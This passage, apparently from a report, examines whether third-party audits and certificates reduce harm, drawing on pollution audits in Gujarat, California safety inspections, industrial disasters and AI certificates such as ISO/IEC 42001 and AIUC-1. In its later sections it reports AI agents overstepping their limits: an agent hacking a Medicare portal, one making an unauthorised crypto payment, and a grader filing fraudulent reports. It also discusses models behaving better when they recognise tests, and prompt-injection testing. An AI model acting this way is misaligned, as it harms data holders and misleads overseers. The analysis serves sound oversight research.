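| Responsible Care from 2005 | Pollution and accidents | Yes | Yes | No detectable change from adding audits |
| TRUSTe | Junk mail, spyware and similar practices | Partly | Little | Certified sites worse |

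The contrast between OHSAS 18001 and ISO 9001 suggests that a certificate does most to reduce the harm its standard covers. A buyer worried about a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice can therefore expect less from a general AI management certificate than from one that covers medical advice. However, Responsible Care had a code devoted to pollution and still failed to reduce it, so covering the right harm is not enough if companies can choose easy targets.

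Independent records of harm matter mainly because they show whether a programme works. Without the EPA's data, the association's claims that Responsible Care had succeeded would have been hard to challenge, although the data did not make the programme's members cleaner. Most AI products have no comparable records. American employers must log work injuries whether or not they hold a certificate, but no agency collects similar figures on harmful chatbot conversations. A certifier could require its clients to report such figures, but researchers would also need them from uncertified companies to compare the two groups.

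The effect of threatening to withdraw a certificate is harder to assess. TRUSTe and Responsible Care almost never punished anyone and did badly, which fits the idea that sanctions matter. But Potoski and Prakash found benefits from ISO 14001 despite its weak sanctions. The threat is also credible only if the certifier can withstand losing a client. A certifier with thousands of factories as clients can drop one without much loss, but a certifier of frontier AI developers might have only three or four clients. The nuclear institute managed with few members because a regulator with the power to close plants backed it. Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear companies, whereas AI developers compete intensely and lose customers if they delay a product.

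Another difference is who pays for the harm. Workplace injuries cost employers money through compensation claims and lost working time, so a safety system that prevents them partly pays for itself. An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent the theft of its models, but less reason to prevent fraud that criminals commit with its chatbot, because the victims bear most of the losses. If this incentive partly explains the success of OHSAS 18001, certificates may do more for AI developers' own security than for the safety of people outside the company.

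AI products also change faster than factories. A chemical plant certified in January will have mostly the same equipment and hazards in December. An AI company may replace its main model several times in that period, and each new model can fail in ways the auditor never considered.

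## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and failed inspections

Most auditors and certifiers have the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe, because they may lose a client to a more lenient rival if they report bad news. Professional rules are supposed to keep them honest. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the company no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

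### How polluting plants bought their audits

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential hired a private audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could fine a plant, close it, or cut off its electricity.

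The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably took no measurements at all. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

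### What changed for half the plants

The experiment covered two industrial regions and all 473 plants there that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. An auditor who invented one reading at each of five plants would have had about a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67).

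In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges made the same surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows the results for suspended particles, an air pollutant that damages health.

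| Share of readings | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Reformed system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

The repeat measurements did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants were spending just enough on filters to stay legal. Auditors under the old system also missed some unusually clean plants. The researchers suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Some of the false readings may therefore have saved the auditor money without benefiting the plant.

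Under the old system, about 29% of auditors' readings across all the pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

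The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most or whether any one alone would achieve the same result. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. With a central pool but no rechecks, plants could still have bribed auditors.

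### Honest reports and cleaner water

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that is equivalent to about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged waste water directly into the environment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30, so many could cut pollution a great deal and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

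Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits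 worth $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

This is a treatment effect on harm, which very few studies of auditing can demonstrate. But because the experiment compared reformed audits with ordinary ones, it cannot show how much pollution, if any, the ordinary audits prevented.

### Surprise inspections in California

Government inspectors are not paid by the employers they inspect. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

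In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that an inspection reduced yearly injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The benefit lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They used data from workers' compensation claims because an inspection often leads employers to log more of their injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

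The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the companies. The estimated effect on employment was a gain of 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 5.8%, so large job losses are unlikely. The interval for sales runs from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 8.8%, so a substantial loss of sales can't be ruled out. Compensation claims averaged about $25,000 a year per employer, so a 26% reduction saves about $6,600 a year. Levine also gives a much larger saving of $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but that figure relies on business executives' survey estimates of the indirect costs of injuries.

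Levine's testimony also describes a selection effect that would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The US government's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise workplaces with good safety systems. Members have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining and staying. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods have no effect. Some firms will still qualify because they happen to have few injuries for two years, and these members will appear to have become safer.

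The California results show that an outside inspection can prevent injuries, but they do not isolate the effect of who pays, because the study compared inspection with no inspection. The 9.4% reduction is also smaller than the 20% that Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel found for OHSAS 18001 certificates. A complete safety system may prevent more injuries than a single inspection, or some of the 20% may be a selection effect that matching failed to remove. The California study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in hazardous industries, so its results may not hold for large companies.

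### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. A few weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, Social Accountability International's (SAI) standard for working conditions. Two inspectors had visited and found that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. When the fire started, the windows were barred and only one exit was open.

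RINA, an Italian certification body, had issued the certificate after a subcontractor carried out the audit. In its report on the fire, SAI said the auditors had missed falsified documents and had not gained access to parts of the factory, according to *Fire kills 286* by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group. A man who had worked at the factory for five years told the group that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came.

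RINA replied that the factory had met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. If managers put out extinguishers for the auditors, RINA's account and the worker's could both be true. That explanation is less convincing for the barred windows, because bars are much harder to put up and take down than extinguishers.

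If the factory paid for its certificate, as is usual, RINA and its subcontractor had a reason to be lenient. But the factory had also passed audits arranged by a customer, the German clothing chain KiK. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK states that an independent firm audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until the firm had no fire-safety faults left to report. A buyer has less reason than a factory owner to want a false pass, although it may want to keep a cheap supplier. Payment by the factory therefore cannot fully explain why auditors missed the danger.

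In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire after the factory's owners refused to pay extortion money. A safety audit could hardly have prevented arson, but working exits would have let more people escape. In 2019 a German court dismissed a claim by victims against KiK because they had filed it too late, so it did not rule on the quality of the audits.

SAI and its accreditation arm, SAAS, said that RINA was "solely responsible" for decisions at the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. They later banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan. RINA says that SAAS also revised the standard significantly, especially on fire safety. In 2018, survivors and labour groups filed a complaint in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months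 of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits. A company may reject a settlement for many reasons, so the refusal is not evidence of fault.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 272 people, including two unborn babies. Vale, the mining company that operated the dam, had hired a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection and certification company. The subsidiary declared the dam stable four months before the collapse. It did so despite documented signs of significant structural problems, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports legal action over the disaster.

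The central allegation concerns the dam's stability factor, which compares its strength with the forces that could make it fail. During an inspection, TÜV SÜD's staff noted that the dam fell short of the required value, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. They then allegedly switched to a new, faulty calculation method that gave a passing result, instead of refusing to sign.

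If this is true, the engineers found the danger themselves and declared the dam stable anyway. That differs from the failure in Karachi and is closer to the one in Gujarat, where auditors reported illegal pollution as legal, although many of them may never have taken a reading.

TÜV SÜD denies liability. One of its lawyers told a court in Munich that the operator is responsible for a dam's stability, as reported in Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*. That argument would not explain why the subsidiary signed the declaration, even if the court accepts it.

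The main cases were still open in mid-2026. A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February, and prosecutors in Munich said in May that they expected to finish their investigation by early 2027. About 1,400 claimants are also seeking around €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich civil court, according to Pogust Goodhead, the law firm representing them (*Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May*, 2026). After three days of hearings, the firm wrote that the court would call technical experts and witnesses (*Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026).

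### The problem of hindsight

Like the Volkswagen scandal, these two disasters cannot show how often such failures happen. Hindsight also changes how people read the evidence. An engineer's worried note looks damning after a dam collapses, but engineers may have written similar notes about dams that are still standing.

The experiments do not have this weakness. Duflo and colleagues included every eligible plant in two regions and held the lottery before anyone knew what the auditors would report. Cal/OSHA likewise chose workplaces to inspect without knowing who would later be injured. The case that auditors' incentives matter therefore does not depend on the Karachi and Brumadinho examples.

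But Gujarat was an unusual place to test auditors, because the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the experiment began that the reports were unreliable. False passes were probably more common there than in most audit markets, and the same reform may achieve less where auditors are already fairly honest. Neither experiment provides much evidence about catastrophes such as dam collapses, which are too rare to study in a few hundred plants or workplaces.

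The disasters can still help show which reforms might have worked. In Karachi, a surprise second visit might have revealed the missing extinguishers and blocked exits, but paying auditors from a central pool might have changed little, because KiK's audits had also passed the factory. At Brumadinho, a second measurement would have added little if the engineers already knew that the dam fell short. But they would have had less reason to sign if Vale had not been able to choose or replace them.

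### Rechecking an AI audit

The Gujarat reform depended on measurements that a second team could repeat, and some AI audits produce such measurements. Suppose a regulator allows a medical chatbot to give dangerous advice in at most 1% of test conversations, and an auditor reports 9 failures in 1,000. A second team runs 1,000 similar conversations and finds 25. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the regulator would have good reason to question the first result. The developer would have to keep the audited version available, because otherwise it could blame the gap on an update.

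Rechecking is harder when the audit covers a company's procedures. A second auditor can find that a training record is fake or that a safety committee never met. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether an incident plan is good enough, and the regulator could not easily tell an honest disagreement from a favour to a client. Accuracy bonuses would be hard to calculate for the same reason.

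Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more firms volunteered for the reformed system than were needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier AI model, and each would need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year where start-up costs are high, which would give the auditor time to learn. But a longer assignment would also make it easier for the auditor to become friendly with the company.

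Independence rules for AI auditors can limit shareholdings and consulting work, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can reward leniency with another contract. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with the same plant, but this did not solve the problem because a reputation for leniency could still attract other plants. Honest audits also reduced pollution there only where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed. An AI developer has much less reason to fix a model if it can publish a critical audit and keep selling the model unchanged.

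## Certificates for AI: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main certificate for companies that develop or use AI. Its auditors examine procedures, which are hard for a second team to recheck. AIUC-1 is a newer American standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. To earn it, a company must also let testers attack its agent.

### From scope to certificate

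Suppose the medical chatbot company wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the steps. Tamura works for Schellman, an American firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

The company begins by choosing the scope, meaning which AI systems to include. It could include the chatbot and leave out an experimental model that only its researchers use. It also states its role for each included system. Producers develop AI systems, providers supply them, and users apply them in their own work.

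The company then assesses risks, such as biased or dangerous advice, and writes an impact assessment of how the chatbot could affect patients and society. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data management and the life cycle of AI systems. The company uses its assessments to decide which controls it needs, and records the decisions in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it leaves out. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) warns buyers that the certificate does not show which controls the holder excluded. Tesseract sells checks on suppliers' AI certificates, so it profits from buyers' doubts, but this point is easy to verify.

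The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor spends a day or two reading documents and meeting the people in charge, then reports any gaps. The company usually has 4 to 12 weeks to close them. The second stage takes 3 to 9 days, or longer at a large company. Sigman (2025), who works for Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the controls work. The company must correct any breach of the standard before it receives the certificate.

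The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns after 12 and 24 months for shorter surveillance audits and checks only a sample of the controls. By Tamura's figures, a company undergoes roughly 8 to 21 days of auditing over the three years.

Neither Tamura nor Sigman describes a step in which the auditor tests a model. The first audit covers every control in scope, but the evidence consists of documents, records, interviews and observation. If a company's policy requires 1,000 test conversations before each new version of its chatbot, an auditor who asks for the records of several versions may discover that staff skipped the test for one of them. But the standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous advice, so if the company allows 5% and measures 4%, the auditor may find everything in order. How strict the auditor is determines whether they ask how the company justified 5% in its impact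 assessment or only check that the assessment exists.

### Who checks the certifiers

Companies could buy certificates as soon as ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out about 19 months later, on 7 July 2025. It covers auditors' competence, how long an audit should take and the documents certifiers issue, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an anonymous reference page.

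Two accreditation bodies accredited certifiers before it was published, using older, more general rules. Tesseract's timeline shows that the American body, ANAB, accredited Schellman in September 2024, and its Dutch counterpart accredited BSI, the British Standards Institution, that December. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, accredited BSI in November 2025. A certificate from early 2025 may be as good as one issued today, but the certifier had to meet less specific requirements.

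Accreditation still provides a real check on certifiers. Sigman writes that the accreditation body watches a certifier audit a client, reviews the certifier's methods, and repeats the process every year. But some companies have advertised unaccredited certificates. Before ISO had published even the final draft of the standard, one organisation claimed to be the first in the world to hold the certificate.

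Buyers may struggle to tell the difference. In August 2026 Tesseract searched more than 9,000 records in UKAS's public register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its accreditation. An international database of certificates does not let users list certificates by certifier. Tesseract advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier gained accreditation for this standard, and the statement of applicability.

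### The European standard

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to the think tank CEPA. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give companies this presumption.

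The presumption gives companies a stronger reason to follow the European standard than a marketing advantage would. The legal duties behind the standard are also more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation set many of its own objectives. But a company can document its quality controls perfectly and still build a bad product, so compliance is also evidence of process. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, and researchers will have to wait even longer for data on whether companies that follow the standard cause less harm.

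### Who holds the certificate

CEPA names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders, and says that the Amazon, Google and Microsoft certificates cover only parts of their AI operations. The table gives more detail for four companies. It draws on statements by Microsoft (2025), IBM and Oracle, on OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, and on Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

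| Company | What the certificate covers | Certifier and date, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and its business chat product | Mastermind, by March 2025 |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models sold through Azure, and Security Copilot | – |
| IBM | Granite, its family of open models | Schellman |
| Oracle | Several separate management systems, including one for AI services in its cloud | Schellman |
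| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Probably by June 2026 |

These scopes differ so much that "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" means little unless the scope is stated. For example, a customer who buys an OpenAI model through Azure is relying on an audit of how Microsoft manages the model. That audit would not normally cover how OpenAI trained it.

IBM says that its certification took less than three months and that Schellman found no breaches of the standard. IBM may already have been managing AI well, or the auditors may not have looked very hard. IBM also praises Schellman's independence and their "trusted, long-term relationship", although losing a long-standing client would be costly for an auditor.

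### OpenAI's certificate and its misbehaving agents

After a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. By 16 October it had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI typically took months to find or publish them.

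In one case, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet and made an unauthorised payment from it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it should go ahead.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the easiest to follow because the government has released emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

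OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it occurred, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for public tip-offs. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

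It is unclear whether the certificate covered this agent. OpenAI says the certificate covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", and that OpenAI acts as both a producer and a provider of AI. An internal research agent is not a consumer or business product, which suggests it was outside the scope. But producers develop and test models, and OpenAI was doing that when many of these incidents happened, so an auditor could reasonably have examined how it supervised those models. The certificate and the statement of applicability might settle the question.

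OpenAI's security audits had a narrower scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight enterprise products under SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy, but none is an internal research agent. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, which includes the day of the Medicare breach. An auditor could still have given the listed products a clean report for that period.

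The timing adds more doubt because OpenAI's page does not say when it received the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. EFROS's *OpenAI ChatGPT*, an unofficial tracker, recorded no such certificate as of May 2026. Another tracker, StackPosture, listed it as verified on 10 June. If StackPosture is right, OpenAI already held the certificate when its agent entered the Medicare portal nine days later. If EFROS is also right, some of the 19 cases, the earliest of which dates from January, happened before certification.

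The incidents also bear on the quality of OpenAI's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Yet according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training, evaluation and deployment. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was still rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues in mid-September. A critic could say that auditors had certified a system with a serious gap, though a certifier could reply that a management system is meant to find and close such gaps.

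### Why the incidents are weak evidence about certification

The Medicare breach suggests that a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have a serious incident. This is expected even if certification reduces risk, just as a vaccine that prevents half of all infections still leaves many vaccinated people ill. CEPA writes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that people cannot misuse Anthropic's Claude.

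To show that certification had no effect, a researcher would need to know whether OpenAI would still have had 19 incidents without it, rather than, say, 30. Comparing OpenAI with an uncertified developer would help only if the two were similar in other ways and searched equally hard for incidents.

The number of cases a company finds depends heavily on how many runs it reviews. OpenAI reviewed billions. A rival with the same rate of misbehaviour that reviewed only a hundredth as many would find 19 × 0.01 = 0.19 cases on average, so it would most likely find none and appear to have a perfect record. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all evaluation runs and all runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, so it may report more cases next year even if its agents behave better.

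Certification also had little time to have an effect. If OpenAI obtained its certificate in late May or early June, most of the incidents happened before that date or within a few weeks after it. The models involved had been in development for longer.

Governments could make comparisons between developers fairer by requiring all of them to report. Australia plans a regulator with power to penalise AI companies that do not quickly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. That would produce comparable records, at least of these incidents in Australia, for companies with and without certificates.

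### AIUC-1 tests the agent

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Its founders include former Anthropic staff. According to KPMG, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the American research organisation MITRE.

AIUC-1 covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It turns broader frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, into specific requirements for agents. Certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and testers repeat the tests at least quarterly, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). In a typical scenario, a tester might hide an instruction in a document ("send this file to the following address") to see whether the agent obeys, an attack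 that security researchers call prompt injection.

Outside firms carry out AIUC-1 audits. In February 2026 Schellman (2026) announced that it was the first firm authorised to do so. Another firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation. AI Era's *AIUC-1* says that the standard divides the work differently from SOC 2, under which the auditor issues the report itself, and that AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

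The accounting firm KPMG obtained the certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its AI tools. CFO Dive reports that the tool went through more than 900 technical tests covering false statements, harmful content, prompt injection and conversations on high-risk subjects. KPMG said testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

A clean result in 900 tests is much stronger evidence than a policy document, but it still leaves room for failures. If an agent fails in a share *p* of comparable situations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible:

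$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 900 tests, the limit is about 0.33%, or one failure in 300. The limit for any particular danger is higher, because only some of the tests concern it. If 100 of the 900 tests involved prompt injection, the agent could still fail against up to 3% of such attacks. These figures also assume that the tests resemble what the agent will face in use. Most ordinary tasks are easier than an adversarial test, so failures in daily use may be much rarer, but an attacker can keep trying until something works.

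ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates and a SOC 2 report are not three independent signs that a product is safe. Sensiba advertises that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives companies a head start on AIUC-1 because some controls overlap. The same audit firm may also check more than one of them. AIUC-1 mainly adds the repeated attacks.

AIUC-1 would probably not have covered the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare portal. Its named holders include products such as the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, whereas OpenAI's agent was internal. A developer may test all its products and still cause harm with its internal systems.

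### The accountants join in

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC announced an assurance service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. The service is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of a service company's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a "Type 2" report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year. Sigman notes that SOC 2 has no AI-specific requirements, although a company can add some. SOC 2 and AIUC-1 therefore complement each other: SOC 2 might reveal that former employees can still log in to an agent's database, while AIUC-1 might reveal that a customer can trick the agent into disclosing its contents.

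The AICPA and AIUC call their service the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Business risk, like the financial risk that MSCI rates, is narrower than harm to other people.

Much also depends on how carefully accountants do the SOC 2 half. According to CertPro, which sells compliance services, the AICPA has advised reviewers to look at several SOC 2 engagements when an accounting firm performs many of them, and to check how the firm uses templates and automation. This suggests the AICPA is worried that some auditors issue near-identical reports without examining each company.

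### Could insurance claims become outcome data?

AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to be strict that most certifiers lack. If an insurer has to pay when a certified agent causes damage, a lenient certificate costs it money. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors who passed a polluting plant did not pay for the damage. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on the company's $40 million fundraising, argues that an insurance premium disciplines companies faster than a framework document does and in effect serves as the audit.

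The argument works only for losses the policy covers. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm the policy excludes, or harm to people who cannot sue. AIUC also earns money from certification, so it has to weigh the income from an extra client against the claims that client might bring. If another insurer carries most of the risk, AIUC has less reason to be strict.

Insurance claims would still be useful to researchers, because they record events after a product is in use and insurers know how many policies they have sold. Suppose 10% of uncertified agents lead to a claim each year, compared with 5% of certified ones. By the calculation used earlier for incident rates, an insurer with about 430 agents of each kind would have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. It could improve the comparison by adjusting for how much and for what purposes customers use each agent.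 But an insurer that covers only certified agents would have no comparison group.

No insurer appears to have published claim rates for agents with and without AIUC-1. These rates are hard to calculate partly because AI losses fall under many kinds of policy, including cyber insurance, professional liability and cover for company directors (Snape, 2026, *Does AI need its own insurance market?*). If a chatbot leaks a client's secrets, one insurer may record a cyber claim and another a professional liability claim. Insurers would need to mark which claims involved AI before anyone could count them.

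A lower premium for certified agents would show that an insurer expects fewer losses, but it would not replace claims data. Until insurers have enough claims, they must judge AI companies partly on paperwork, so their expectations would rest largely on the same tests and documents as the certificate. Insurers have also refused cover to companies that lack documented AI oversight, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching*.

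### A passed test is not an outcome

An agent may change after it passes a test. OpenAI's flagship model was GPT-6 Astra in mid-October 2026, and by the end of November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that switched to the newer model could have passed its last quarterly test with a model it no longer used. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the next surveillance visit could be almost a year away, although a well-run management system should make the certified company do its own retest.

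Customers also use the same agent differently. One company may have an agent draft emails for staff to approve, while another lets it send emails itself and connects it to the payroll system. A successful prompt injection would embarrass the first company, but at the second it could also empty the bank account. An evaluator can test common setups but not every customer's.

Models may also recognise tests and behave better in them. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety results, described more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does something dangerous 1% of the time in the other 10% and in real use. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests will see about one failure and report a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate.

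This arithmetic does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra misbehaves more in use, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. But the more often models recognise tests, the less an auditor can conclude from good behaviour. Testers can make scenarios more realistic by copying customers' files and tools, or they can study records of real use. AIUC-1 draws on past incidents, which should make its tests more realistic, though these are less useful in testing for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

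The graders may be unreliable too. When OpenAI's agent downloaded the hospital data, the AI model that marked its work did not consistently flag this as a problem. According to Forlini, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation on 6 October. A certifier that uses AI to mark thousands of test results would need people to recheck a random sample, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

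### The certifiers' case

Certifiers can fairly say that critics compare their work with an ideal no buyer can get. Without certificates, a hospital that wants a chatbot must rely on the supplier's promises or send its own questionnaire, which few hospitals have the expertise to write. An audit at least establishes that someone is responsible for the chatbot, that the supplier has considered how it could harm patients, and that the supplier's staff follow some of its written rules. Microsoft presents its certificate as independent confirmation that it has a working system for managing AI risks.

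Preparing for the audit may also improve a company. Tamura recommends an optional review beforehand to find gaps, and the company has to correct any breaches the auditors find. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video tools, told CEPA that standards gave the company structure for AI risk management, data security and privacy. Synthesia benefits from its reputation for good governance, but the claim is plausible. Certification to OHSAS 18001, another management-system standard, appears to have reduced injuries.

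IBM's result suggests that any benefit is more likely to come from preparing for the audit than from the audit itself. If auditors found nothing to correct, the audit probably changed little, and any improvement must have come earlier, while IBM was preparing. A researcher could look for this effect by asking companies for their incident logs from the year before they started preparing.

Certifiers can also answer the complaint that ISO/IEC 42001 does not test models by pointing to AIUC-1, which does. Sensiba recommends pursuing both, with ISO/IEC 42001 for the company's governance and AIUC-1 for the agents. A company can learn from a failed attack test that something is wrong, but it still needs someone with the authority and budget to fix it. A hospital shown both certificates would learn more from the test results, especially if the supplier disclosed how many tests its chatbot had failed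 and what it changed afterwards.

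## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

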